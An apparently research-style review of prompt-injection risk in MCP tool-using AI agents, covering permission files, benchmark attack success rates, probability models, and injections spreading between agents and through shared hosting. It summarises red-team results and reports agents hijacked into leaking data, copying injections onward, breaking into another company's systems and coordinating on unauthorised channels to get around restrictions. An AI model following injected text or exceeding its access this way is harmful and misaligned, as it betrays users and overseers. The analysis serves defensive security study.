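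Finished products combine all three capabilities far more often than the random draws do. The AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents in the second quarter of 2026, found all three in 98 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. In eight of the ten classes of agent, every product had all three, and the other two classes had one exception each. Netskope's *89% of AI Agents Are One Bad Document Away From Being Weaponized* cautions that the assessment is an early-stage evaluation, not a certified benchmark. The assessment also counts any outbound action, a broader category than the sending tools of Zhao and colleagues. Even so, the gap between 98% and the random-draw figures is so wide that definitions alone probably don't explain it. Developers design agents to do whole jobs, which often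 involve looking something up, using the customer's own information and sending off the result.

Users' permission settings determine which of a product's capabilities it can use unattended. UpGuard (2026) studied these settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 18,470 permission files that developers had left in public GitHub projects. Of these files, 21.3% let the agent download and upload data without asking, through a general web-transfer command, and 11.4% gave it broad permission to fetch web pages. Only 1.1% had any rule that forbade an action.

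Reading files often needs no permission either. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode runs a set of read-only commands without asking, including one that displays a file's contents, though its file tools ask before reading outside the project folder. This suggests that in about a fifth of the configurations, an agent could read outside content, read private data and send that data out, all without asking permission. But the project may contain nothing private, and Claude Code has an optional sandbox that restricts network access. Developers who publish their permission files may also be less careful than others.

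None of these measurements shows which MCP servers people connect together. The most promising source is the dataset by Tounoussi and colleagues, who collected 9,200 server declarations from configuration files in public projects. They matched 5,975 of them to known servers but haven't yet measured how accurate the matches are. They leave the question of which servers appear together for future research. An answer would replace the random draw with real sets of servers, but those sets would still omit the hosts' built-in tools and may include servers that nobody uses.

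In practice, the sets of tools people use may vary widely. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) counted 4,524 unique server configurations among fewer than 10,000 developers, only half of whom had any server. Some of these configurations may be the same server with different settings. But if much of the variety is real, a company can't review one standard set of tools and assume the result holds for all its staff.

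### A route without an attack

Even an accurate list of routes would include many that an attacker could not use. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) searched 67 agent projects for sensitive operations, such as running commands or contacting a network, and found 23,866. Cui traced an input that might influence the operation in 41% of them, and found signs of a safeguard, such as a list of permitted values, in 13%. Cui then examined 22 cases in detail, with tests to reproduce the behaviour. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards made the other 20 safe under the conditions tested. The 22 cases were not a random sample, so the proportion that were safe can't be applied to agents in general, but they do show that the presence of a powerful operation is weak evidence of a vulnerability.

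The tools in a route also have to work together in practice. When Zhao and colleagues tested ten combinations, one failed in all ten attempts, which they attribute to its three tools being largely unrelated. Random draws produce many such mismatched sets, so the calculation overstates the danger in this respect.

Agents can also move data between tools during ordinary-looking work. *MCPHunt* (2026) gave agents eight servers, including ones for files, a database, web requests and a browser, and measured how often they moved sensitive data between tools in violation of policy. GPT-5.4 did so in 19.0% to 26.7% of cases across three versions of a risky environment. No model did so in harmless environments.

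Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues tested one combination of three popular tools with several models, using three hosts and varied wording. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 45 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the injection in 35 of 45. The route was the same each time, so the difference came from how likely each model was to follow the injection. These are all 2025 models, and an attacker with more time might have found wording that worked on the resistant ones.

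## How attack success changes as servers are added

A route makes an attack possible, but whether the attack works also depends on how many chances the attacker gets and how many things have to go right. Adding servers mostly affects the number of chances.

### Many chances and many steps

The earlier formula for repeated injections also covers an agent that reads from several sources, any one of which could carry an attack. With *n* independent entry points and a probability *p* of success at each, the chance of at least one success is

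1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At *p* = 5%, the chance is 23% with five entry points and 64% with twenty.

Other attacks need several things to happen. If an attack has *m* steps, and each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the rest, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

*p*^*m*

This step formula describes an attack that must get past several barriers, such as a filter on incoming text, the model itself, and a user who has to approve the final action. At *p* = 5%, an attack with three steps succeeds once in 8,000 attempts.

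A new server often raises *n* by giving outside text another way in, but it rarely raises *m* by adding another barrier against the attacker.

Real agents fit neither formula exactly, because the chance of success varies between entry points and between steps. One weak entry point can account for most of the total risk. An agent with nine entry points at 0.1% and one at 5% has a total risk of 5.9%. Later steps can succeed more often than the first, because a model that has accepted an injected instruction may treat the remaining tool calls as ordinary work. If it accepts the instruction 0.1% of the time and then completes each of two further steps 90% of the time, the attack succeeds about once in 1,200 attempts. Setting *p* to 0.1% for all three steps would give one in a billion.

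### One compromised server among several

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) connected agents to one, two, three or five MCP servers, with an attacker controlling one server each time. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. The last column below shows what the entry-point formula would predict if every server were a separate opening with the same 47.8% chance.

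| Servers | Attack success rate | Cascade rate | Entry-point formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | n/a | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% | 96.1% |

The formula predicts too much growth because the number of compromised servers never changed. Adding servers increased only the number of things an injection could affect. An agent with one server can misuse only that server's tools, while an agent with five may also have access to files, a code repository, a database and a messaging service.

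The cascade rate, which measures how often an attack also compromised the operations of other servers, supports this explanation. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all attempts or only of the successful ones. Attacks that stayed within the compromised server fell from 47.8% of attempts with one server to 5.9% with five under the first reading, or 21.6% under the second. Either way, the whole increase in attack success came from attacks that crossed to other servers. Strict isolation between servers cut the success of such attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%.

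The growth was also surprisingly regular. Each added server reduced the share of failed attacks by about a fifth, from 52.2% to 41.6%, then 32.9%, and then 21.7% after two more. For *n* servers, the results are close to

1 − 0.522 × 0.8^(*n* − 1)

In the four measurements, it is as if each extra server had a 20% chance of making an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed. This pattern only describes those measurements and can't carry over to a more resistant model. If a model follows an injection 0.1% of the time with one server, the same pattern would predict 59% with five, and there is no reason to think that connecting four ordinary servers would weaken a model's resistance that much.

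Maloyan and Namiot tested only three models, all from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), with five server implementations, one of which they wrote for the study. They warn that agents with dozens of servers may behave differently. They give no margins of error for the results at each server count and don't say which servers they added first. The order could matter a great deal, because the Slack server lets the agent send messages, while a database gives it access to more data that an attacker could steal.

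Each new server also gives the model more tool descriptions to read, and Tang and colleagues found that 50 extra tools made a model worse at ordinary tasks. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of having more targets. Adding servers with nothing worth attacking, such as calculators, would better test whether the extra descriptions alone make attacks succeed more often.

How an agent connects to its tools may also matter. Maloyan and Namiot found that cross-server attacks succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when agents used MCP and 19.7% when they called equivalent tools directly. They summarise the effect of MCP as an increase of 23% to 41%, but their results for three types of attack show increases of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points.

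### Benchmarks with several servers

Larger benchmarks use realistic sets of servers but don't measure how attack success changes as servers are added. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has 245 test cases on real servers for browsing, finance, maps, code repositories and web search. Each case pairs a task with exactly one of 20 types of attack, and about three quarters of the attacks come from a server. Automatic checks record whether the agent completed the user's task and, separately, whether the attacker achieved their aim. The second check matters because slightly more than half of the attacks are meant to go unnoticed, so a user could receive a plausible answer from an agent that has leaked their data.

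Every model that Zong and colleagues tested was vulnerable, and models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks. But the study's design doesn't show how adding a server affects attack success. Measuring that would require running the same task and attack repeatedly with different numbers of servers connected.

In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) tested four OpenAI models on tasks involving email, documents and cryptocurrency. They counted an attack as successful only if a log of the tool calls confirmed the harm. Attacks with one main entry point succeeded in 36.5% of runs, compared with 27.3% for compound attacks, which combined several entry points or steps.

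The expected success rate would be 13.3% if every compound attack had needed two independent steps (the step formula) and 59.7% if either of two openings had been enough (the entry-point formula). The measured rate lies between them, as expected from a mixture of the two kinds, but is much closer to the step formula's result. Hao and Tan suggest that the extra steps gave attacks more opportunities to fail. The drop in success from single to compound attacks was uneven. For GPT-4o, the success rate of attacks through tool descriptions fell from 36.1% to 14.0%, whereas for GPT-4.1-mini, attacks through a malicious server succeeded slightly more often in compound form. All four models are old by late 2026, so the comparison between single and compound attacks is more useful than the rates themselves.

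### How often newer models follow injections

The value of *p* has fallen steeply for some models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan created with AI developers and British and American government institutes. Gray Swan ran the tests itself, using 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts.

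| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. The choice of model can therefore change the risk far more than the number of servers did in Maloyan and Namiot's study, where the attack success rate grew by a factor of only 1.6 between one server and five. The results are also evidence against the trade-off that Zong and colleagues found between capability and resistance to injection, because Fable 5.1 outperformed Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests while resisting more injections.

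The success rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in computer use, where the agent operates a screen as a person would. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, the category closest to an ordinary MCP server. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in computer use they succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200. A server that lets an agent control a whole computer could add more risk than several servers that return data in a fixed form.

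These rates depend on the attacker and on the safeguards in place. Anthropic reports only on models that Gray Swan's competitions had not targeted. It notes that targeted models usually do worse, since competitors tailor their attacks to them. A determined attacker would do the same, so 0.1% probably understates the success rate of someone who has studied Fable 5.1 closely. However, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the injection-specific safeguards in Anthropic's products, and those safeguards could lower the rate for users.

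The results also change as attackers find new methods. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the same benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8%, but the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun requiring testers to leave some of its other safety filters on. The new attacks are the more likely cause of the increase, because Anthropic found no sign that the filters made its models less resistant.

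The Decoder's headline refers to another test, in which browser attacks failed in all 129 scenarios. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, 1.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded even with improved safeguards. The newer result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the problem is solved. If each scenario counts as one independent test, zero successes in 129 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

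*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. OpenAI's published score for indirect attacks gives a *p* of 2.87%. This is less favourable than Anthropic's figures, but the two can't be ranked because they come from different tests, and a model's score depends on how strong the attacks are.

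### What a lower rate does to each formula

The table below applies both formulas to four single-attempt rates. The first is Maloyan and Namiot's one-server result. The second is for Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the other two are for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The rates come from different tests, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but isn't a precise history.

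| *p* | At least one success in 10 chances | Chances needed for a risk of at least 50% | Three steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.8% | 99.8% | 2 | 1 in 9 |
| 4.7% | 38.2% | 15 | 1 in 9,600 |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 173 | 1 in 16 million |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 693 | 1 in 1 billion |

Under the entry-point formula, the benefit of a lower *p* depends on how many chances the attacker has. When *n* × *p* is small, the total risk is roughly *n* × *p*, so it falls almost in proportion to *p*. Between the second and last rows, *p* falls by a factor of 47, and the risk over ten chances falls by a factor of 38. But with a thousand chances, the risk falls only from almost 100% to 63%.

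The step formula magnifies any reduction in *p*. When *p* falls by a factor of 47, the chance of three successes in a row falls by a factor of about 104,000. But this applies only if the model resists all three steps equally. If it resists only the first step and carries out the rest as routine work, the chance of success falls by a factor of 47.

The formula counts only texts that contain an attack, and most emails don't, so an agent that reads 50 emails a day won't have an even chance of being hijacked just because it has read 693 of them in two weeks. Estimating a model's yearly risk from its test score also requires knowing how often attackers try.

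Across all users, attack attempts may grow faster than models' resistance improves. If attempts ever grew as fast as ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls did in 2026 (98-fold in seven months), more attacks would succeed than before even if models became 47 times more resistant, though fewer would succeed per tool call.

### Why agents built on the same model fail together

Repeated attacks can depart far from the independence that both formulas assume. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38.2% with ten and 99.2% with a hundred. A likely reason is that the model handles some situations well, however the attack is worded, and others badly. Further attempts add little because they keep failing in the situations it handles well, and an early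 attempt has usually already succeeded in the others.

Opus 5 shows a smaller gap of the same kind, with 4.8% after 15 attempts instead of the 5.8% expected if attempts were independent. The Fable 5.1 figures match the formula, but they are based on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 test runs, too few to show whether attempts are independent.

Correlation therefore makes a long series of attempts against one agent less dangerous than the formula predicts, but it makes a single success more damaging when many agents are exposed to the same attack. In Anthropic's example, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes "compromises every agent that summarizes it" if the attack works.

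Suppose a thousand agents use the same model, and a given email has a 0.1% chance of compromising each of them. If the agents fail independently, each email will compromise about one agent on average, and almost never more than five. If they all respond to the same text in the same way, one email in a thousand will compromise every agent and the rest will compromise none. The average is still one agent per email, but an attacker who tries 693 different emails now has an even chance of finding one that compromises all thousand agents.

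The general case is a standard result in statistics. If *N* agents each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is *ρ*, the variance of the share that fail is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]

As *N* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but *ρ* stays the same. Adding agents therefore can't average out the risk unless *ρ* is zero. An insurer has the same problem if all the houses it covers stand on one flood plain. For a thousand agents at *p* = 0.1%, the standard deviation is 1 agent when *ρ* is 0, 10 agents when it is 0.1 and 32 agents when it is 1.

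Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. A model's output is partly random, so the same injected text may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Agents that use the same model can have different standing instructions, tools and approval settings. The benchmark results don't provide a value for *ρ* because they measure how often attacks succeed against models, not how often the same text succeeds against separate agents.

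Zhao and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to the same attack, so using several models should reduce the correlation, but it won't remove it. Some attacks work on several models, since Gray Swan chose its 1,804 attacks because they transferred well between models. Because of that selection, the benchmark can't show how common such attacks are in general.

Agents can also share a model without their users realising it. When a safety filter in Fable 5.1 blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead. This happened in 23% of Gray Swan's test runs and in about half of the coding runs. A weakness in Opus 4.8 could therefore affect agents that users believe are running Fable 5.1.

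## How an injection can pass from one agent to another

Agents that use the same model can fail together even if they never communicate. Agents that read each other's output can also fail one after another, because an injection that one agent follows may end up in the text it writes for the next.

### How agents become linked

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts two agents as linked if one can affect, through any channel, what the other reads or does. The channel can be a message, a structured request between programs, or a folder that both agents can read and change.

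Messages between agents are the most obvious route for an injection. A coding agent may hand parts of a job to worker agents and then read their reports, so text that misleads a worker can reach the agent in charge. Documents can also carry an injection between agents whose users don't think of them as connected. An assistant that follows an injection in a supplier's report may copy some of the attacker's text into its summary, and a colleague's assistant that opens the summary will read that text too. Many assistants also keep notes between tasks, and an injection in these notes can affect a document the assistant writes weeks later on another subject. Code repositories can pass on injections in a similar way, because coding agents read the comments and instructions that other agents have added.

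If two agents share credentials for the same account, an attacker who controls one can change the other's files, settings or tools without having to persuade the second agent through injected text. The npm worm Shai-Hulud spread in a similar way, using stolen publishing rights.

In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies, including insurers, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that few had deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding tools that create their own worker agents. Agents working for different employees were otherwise linked mostly through shared documents, calendars and code. For now, a list of the agents a company has deliberately connected is therefore likely to miss most of the links. Some links also cross company boundaries unnoticed, because customers have begun to send their own agents to services built for people.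 A company can cut any link between its own agents, but it needs a contract or platform rules to control a partner's agent, and it may have no influence over a stranger's.

Agents can even have links that nobody intended. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, many of which run separate tasks side by side. One set-up let two supposedly separate environments exchange data over a default network. Another gave each session its own network, which blocked a direct transfer. These tests didn't involve a model, so they show that a path existed but not that an agent would find or use it.

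### The branching ratio

The branching ratio is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. If each agent has *c* contacts, and a compromised agent has a chance *q* of passing the compromise to each of them, then

branching ratio = *c* × *q*

With 20 contacts and a 4% chance, the ratio is 0.8. The first compromised agent leads to 0.8 more on average, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The attack dies out on its own after compromising an average of 5 agents, including the first (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5).

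With 30 contacts and the same 4% chance, the ratio is 1.2. Each step now produces more new cases than the last, about 6 in the tenth step and 38 in the twentieth, until the attack starts to run out of agents it hasn't reached. The only change is that each agent has 50% more contacts; they are all as hard to fool as before.

The table shows the average outcome for several numbers of contacts, all with a 4% chance, in a very large population where links form at random.

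| Contacts per agent | Branching ratio | Result of one compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.7 agents in total |
| 20 | 0.8 | 5 agents in total |
| 24 | 0.96 | 25 agents in total |
| 30 | 1.2 | 31% chance of an outbreak that reaches 31% of all agents |
| 40 | 1.6 | 64% chance of an outbreak that reaches 64% of all agents |

Close to the threshold, a few extra contacts greatly increase the expected number of compromised agents. Going from 10 to 20 contacts triples that number, while going from 20 to 24 multiplies it by five. Among 4,000 agents, a large outbreak at a ratio of 1.2 would reach about 1,250. At that ratio, though, an attack that starts with one agent dies out early 69% of the time, so a company that has seen several small incidents can't conclude that its ratio is below 1.

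The number of contacts needed to reach the threshold is 1/*q*. If *q* is 4%, that is 25 contacts. If it were 0.1%, the single-attempt success rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1, it would be 1,000. But the attack success rate is only one part of *q*. The compromised agent must also put the attacker's text into something it writes, and the next agent must read it, which lowers *q*. Repeated contact raises it, because an agent that reads ten of another's documents gives the attacker ten chances.

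The average can also be misleading when agents share a model. If a given text works on either every agent or none, an average success rate of 4% means that 4% of texts have a branching ratio of 20 and the rest have zero.

### What the theorems assume

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply these results to fleets of AI agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the paper gives only their own views. They prove that a sharp change occurs at a ratio of 1 if links form at random, each link passes on the compromise independently, and the number of agents is very large. Above the threshold, a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of the fleet, where

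*S* = 1 − e^(−*b* × *S*)

and *b* is the branching ratio. This is the source of the 31% and 64% in the table. Each figure is also the chance that a large outbreak occurs, because the first agent must belong to the group that the outbreak can reach.

Nagaraj and Lee then add a second kind of link. A compromised agent may exploit a technical weakness in another, such as a shared credential, or it may send the other agent a request that looks authorised. In their example, the technical links have a ratio of 0.8 and the persuasion links 0.4. An attack that used only one kind would be contained, but the two together have a ratio of 1.2, so an attack that used both could spread. A security team that checked only the technical links would wrongly conclude that the fleet was safe.

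Adding the ratios assumes that an agent that was only persuaded can also pass on the technical compromise, which may not be true. Nagaraj and Lee show that if it can pass on only the persuasion, the threshold depends on the larger of the two ratios. The larger ratio in this example is 0.8, so the attack stays contained. They think the assumption is more likely to hold when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents read.

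Nagaraj and Lee also simulated 4,000 agents, and outbreaks at a ratio of 1.2 reached 31% of them, as the formula predicts. The simulation uses the same assumptions as the theorem, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real agents behave this way. They chose the ratios for illustration and left measuring real ones as an open problem.

Their theorem also covers dividing a fleet into isolated segments. At a ratio of 2, a large outbreak would reach 80% of an undivided fleet but only 5% of a fleet in 16 equal segments. The 5% limit holds only if the attack starts in one segment, and an attacker who could start in all 16 would reach 80%. The limit also fails if the division blocks technical links but agents can still send text between segments, and the ratio for these persuasion links is above 1.

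In another respect, the theorem understates the benefit, because it assumes each agent has as many contacts inside its segment as it had in the whole fleet. If a company split a randomly linked fleet in half and didn't replace the lost links, each agent would lose about half its contacts. A ratio of 1.2 would then fall to about 0.6, which would prevent large outbreaks.

### How the shape of the network matters

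Contacts are rarely spread as evenly in real networks as in the random ones in the theorem. Suppose 90% of agents have 10 contacts and the other 10% have 110, perhaps because they write documents for a whole company. The average is still 20, but the highly connected agents have 55% of all the link ends, so an attack that follows a link will arrive at one of them more than half the time.

After excluding the link it arrived by, the attack then has an average of 64 further contacts to try. At 4%, the branching ratio is 2.56 instead of 0.8. The standard formula in network science, for links that are otherwise random, is

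branching ratio = *q* × (average of *k*(*k* − 1)) / (average of *k*)

where *k* is an agent's number of contacts. Two companies with the same average number of links can therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold.

Links between agents can also help them correct each other, which makes the overall effect of the links harder to predict. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studied teams, such as groups of robots, that must agree on a meeting time despite noise and delayed signals. In a simulated line of 20 agents, the risk of further failures was concentrated near the agent that had failed. When every agent communicated with every other, the risk was the same for all, and in a star-shaped network it was highest for the agent in the centre. More links did not always reduce the risk, because delays could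 make the errors of closely connected agents move together.

These theorems and simulations involve neither language models nor injections, so their numbers don't apply to injections passing between agents. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites more direct evidence from an earlier study, NetSafe, which found that the layout of a network of language-model agents affected its vulnerability to several kinds of attack.

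### Simulations with language models

In 2024, researchers showed that hostile images and text could spread through simulated populations of agents. Researchers have since tried to estimate how far such attacks would spread.

The estimates depend heavily on their inputs. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses success rates from laboratory attacks in a model where each agent has five active contacts per cycle and a 5% chance of being cleaned up. It gives a ratio of 21 to 32, far above the threshold. The paper's formula implies that this range corresponds to success rates of about 39% to 83%. With a success rate of 0.1% and everything else the same, the ratio would be about 0.1. Cleaning half of the compromised agents in each cycle would reduce the original range to about 1.6 to 2.4.

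Wu and colleagues tested one step in the chain, where an agent takes over another agent's unsafe work. They gave four models 20 tasks in a controlled environment. On normal tasks, the models took a prohibited action 0–5% of the time. When they took over unsafe work that a deliberately modified model had started, the rate rose to 40–95%. Each model's rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked it for the same harmful result.

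An agent that rarely starts a harmful task may therefore still continue one that is already under way. But the experiment placed the unsafe work in the model's own history, where it may influence the model more than a message from another agent would. Wu and colleagues also say that they did not demonstrate a cascade, since no agent passed the behaviour on to a third.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traces an injection's full path from agent to agent in simulated groups of 3 to 12 people. Each person had a private assistant that could not contact the others. The assistants read and wrote documents only when their users asked, and one document contained the injection at the start. The table shows the results for 36 simulated workflows not used to develop the attack.

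| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Chance of adopting it after reading an affected document | Runs with a chain of at least four assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

The attack spread less than one might expect from the third column because assistants often didn't encounter it. Depending on the model, only 18% to 55% of the documents that unaffected assistants read contained the attack. Compromised assistants often left the attacker's text out of what they wrote, or changed it too much to keep spreading.

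In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three starting documents, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants that used GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those that used GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each assistant compromised early on passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, less than a tenth of the *AgentWorm* estimates. The number of compromised assistants grew steadily, by about one every two time steps, because the spread depended on how often people happened to share documents.

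A minority of the compromised assistants caused most of the transmissions. The most active 20% caused 69% of them, while 53% passed the attack to no other assistant. Each of the three largest spreaders was the most widely read assistant in its run. In one run, a single document directly compromised 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 cases traced back to it. Clearing one assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak, because the assistant could have read the same document again.

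Several features of the study favoured the attacker. The researchers tuned the attack to each model, every assistant in a run used the same model, and the software did not screen what assistants saved to memory. The main version of the attack also needed assistants to contact an outside service, which strict network limits would have prevented. The people and their work were simulated, so the ratios don't show how often real colleagues would pass on an affected document.

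Models' resistance made attacks harder to develop but did not rule them out. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs to spread reliably enough to test. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. At that point, only about a fifth of attempts reached a second assistant. They note that GPT-5.6 Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage.

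### Spread between deployed agents

Evidence from outside research settings covers only separate parts of the process. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed injections that agents had copied into their own emails and files. An automated attacker that OpenAI uses to test its models had found them in simulated environments, and OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tool calls.

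Attackers, or people experimenting, have also posted injections where many real agents could read them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions, or whether any passed them on.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. This is the closest real case to a failure spreading between agents, although it did not begin with an outsider's injection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to Wu and colleagues, the investigation found roughly 1,200 participants on the board, of which about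 700 joined the attack.

In a separate episode, which Fortune (2026) also covered, OpenAI agents used a public German wiki as a message board. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction that found about 18,000 posts, some containing answers or ways around restrictions.

These cases show that many agents can find a common channel and act on what they read there. We can't calculate a branching ratio from them, because nobody knows how many of the 700 agents joined in response to another agent's message. Some may have reached the same plan independently because they had similar instructions or tasks.

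None of these sources documents an injection that spread from one deployed agent to another in 2025 or 2026. Such a case could be hard to recognise. Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents share a task, no single record may contain everything needed to reconstruct what happened. Investigators tracing a package worm can look up each infected release in a public registry, but no equivalent record exists for the documents that assistants write for their users.

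## Whether a few protocols, hosts and registries are single points of failure

An injection that travels from agent to agent has to succeed at every step, whereas a component that many agents share can expose them all in one step. The official MCP SDKs are a candidate for such a single point of failure, since about four fifths of open-source hosts use one. Other candidates are the networks that carry traffic to remote servers, the registries where people find servers, and the protocol itself. The danger from each depends on how it fails.

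### Four kinds of shared failure

A shared component can cause trouble through an outage, a compromised operator, a flaw in a common library or a weakness in the protocol's design. In an outage, agents lose some of their tools and users may lose a day's work, but no attacker's text reaches a model.

The most direct way for an injection to reach many agents at once is through a compromised hosting platform, registry or developer of a popular server. The service keeps running and agents keep using it, but the attacker may now be able to rewrite tool descriptions or the results that tools return.

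A flaw in a common library usually lets an attacker run code or read data, as Log4Shell did. It leads to prompt injection only if the attacker uses that access to change what a server sends to agents.

A weakness in the protocol's design affects even developers who follow the specification correctly, whether or not they use an official SDK. Some design weaknesses make prompt injection easier, such as letting each server write the tool descriptions that the model reads. Others mainly concern ordinary software security, as does most of a dispute that began in April 2026 over how MCP starts local servers.

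### How concentrated hosting is

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 remote MCP servers, and 76 responded. Of those 76, 65 were on Cloudflare's network. The other 11 were spread over five networks, including those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

To summarise this, Sohail used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. If the networks' shares of the servers are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, then

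index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 1 if a single network has every server, and 1/*n* if *n* networks have equal shares. It is also the chance that two random picks from the list of servers land on the same network. For the 76 servers it is

(65² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 76² = 0.736

This is almost three times 0.25, the threshold for a highly concentrated market that Sohail takes from US antitrust guidelines.

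The result depends heavily on where the servers came from. Sohail took 150 of the 179 from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers, and the other 29 from the official MCP Registry. Of the 76 that responded, 56 came from Smithery and 20 from the official registry. Smithery's platform hosted all 56 of the Smithery servers and none of the other 20. Sohail notes that the sampling inflates the platform's share of the servers, but gives the index only for the combined sample.

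The paper doesn't break down the networks by registry. If all 56 Smithery servers were on Cloudflare's network, 9 of the 20 official-registry servers were there too, and the index for those 20 alone is

(9² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) / 20² = 0.275

This is the lowest value that the paper's totals allow. If some Smithery servers were on other networks, more of the official-registry servers would have to be on Cloudflare's, which would raise their index. But 20 servers are too few for a precise estimate. Even for a random sample, 9 out of 20 would be consistent with a true Cloudflare share anywhere from 23% to 68%.

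The table shows how the combined index would change with the mix of servers, under the same assumption.

| Share of the sample from Smithery | Index |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 |
| 25% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.54 |
| 74% (the actual sample) | 0.74 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Nobody has established which mix of servers is right. For outages, a better measure would weight each server by how much agents use it, since losing one popular server can do more harm than losing a hundred unused ones. Sohail instead sampled equal numbers of Smithery servers from three popularity levels.

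A server on Cloudflare's network may run on another company's machines, with Cloudflare only relaying its traffic. During a Cloudflare outage, agents can't reach the server whether Cloudflare hosts it or only relays its traffic. But an operator who uses Cloudflare only as a relay could probably switch to another route sooner than one who has to move the whole server.

The date of the measurements is uncertain as well. The paper twice dates them to June 2025, but the official registry did not launch until 8 September (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The paper also cites a 2026 version of the security scanner that Sohail used.

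If Sohail collected the data in 2026, the 29 official-registry servers seem too few to be the registry's complete population of remote servers, as Sohail describes them. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, recorded 3,510 servers in that registry on 30 April 2026 and 18,966 on 28 July. These totals include servers that run only on users' own computers, but in August about half of the registry's servers were available only remotely. Sohail may have collected only part of the list, since the registry delivers it in pages. In that case, the 20 servers that responded may not represent the registry even roughly.

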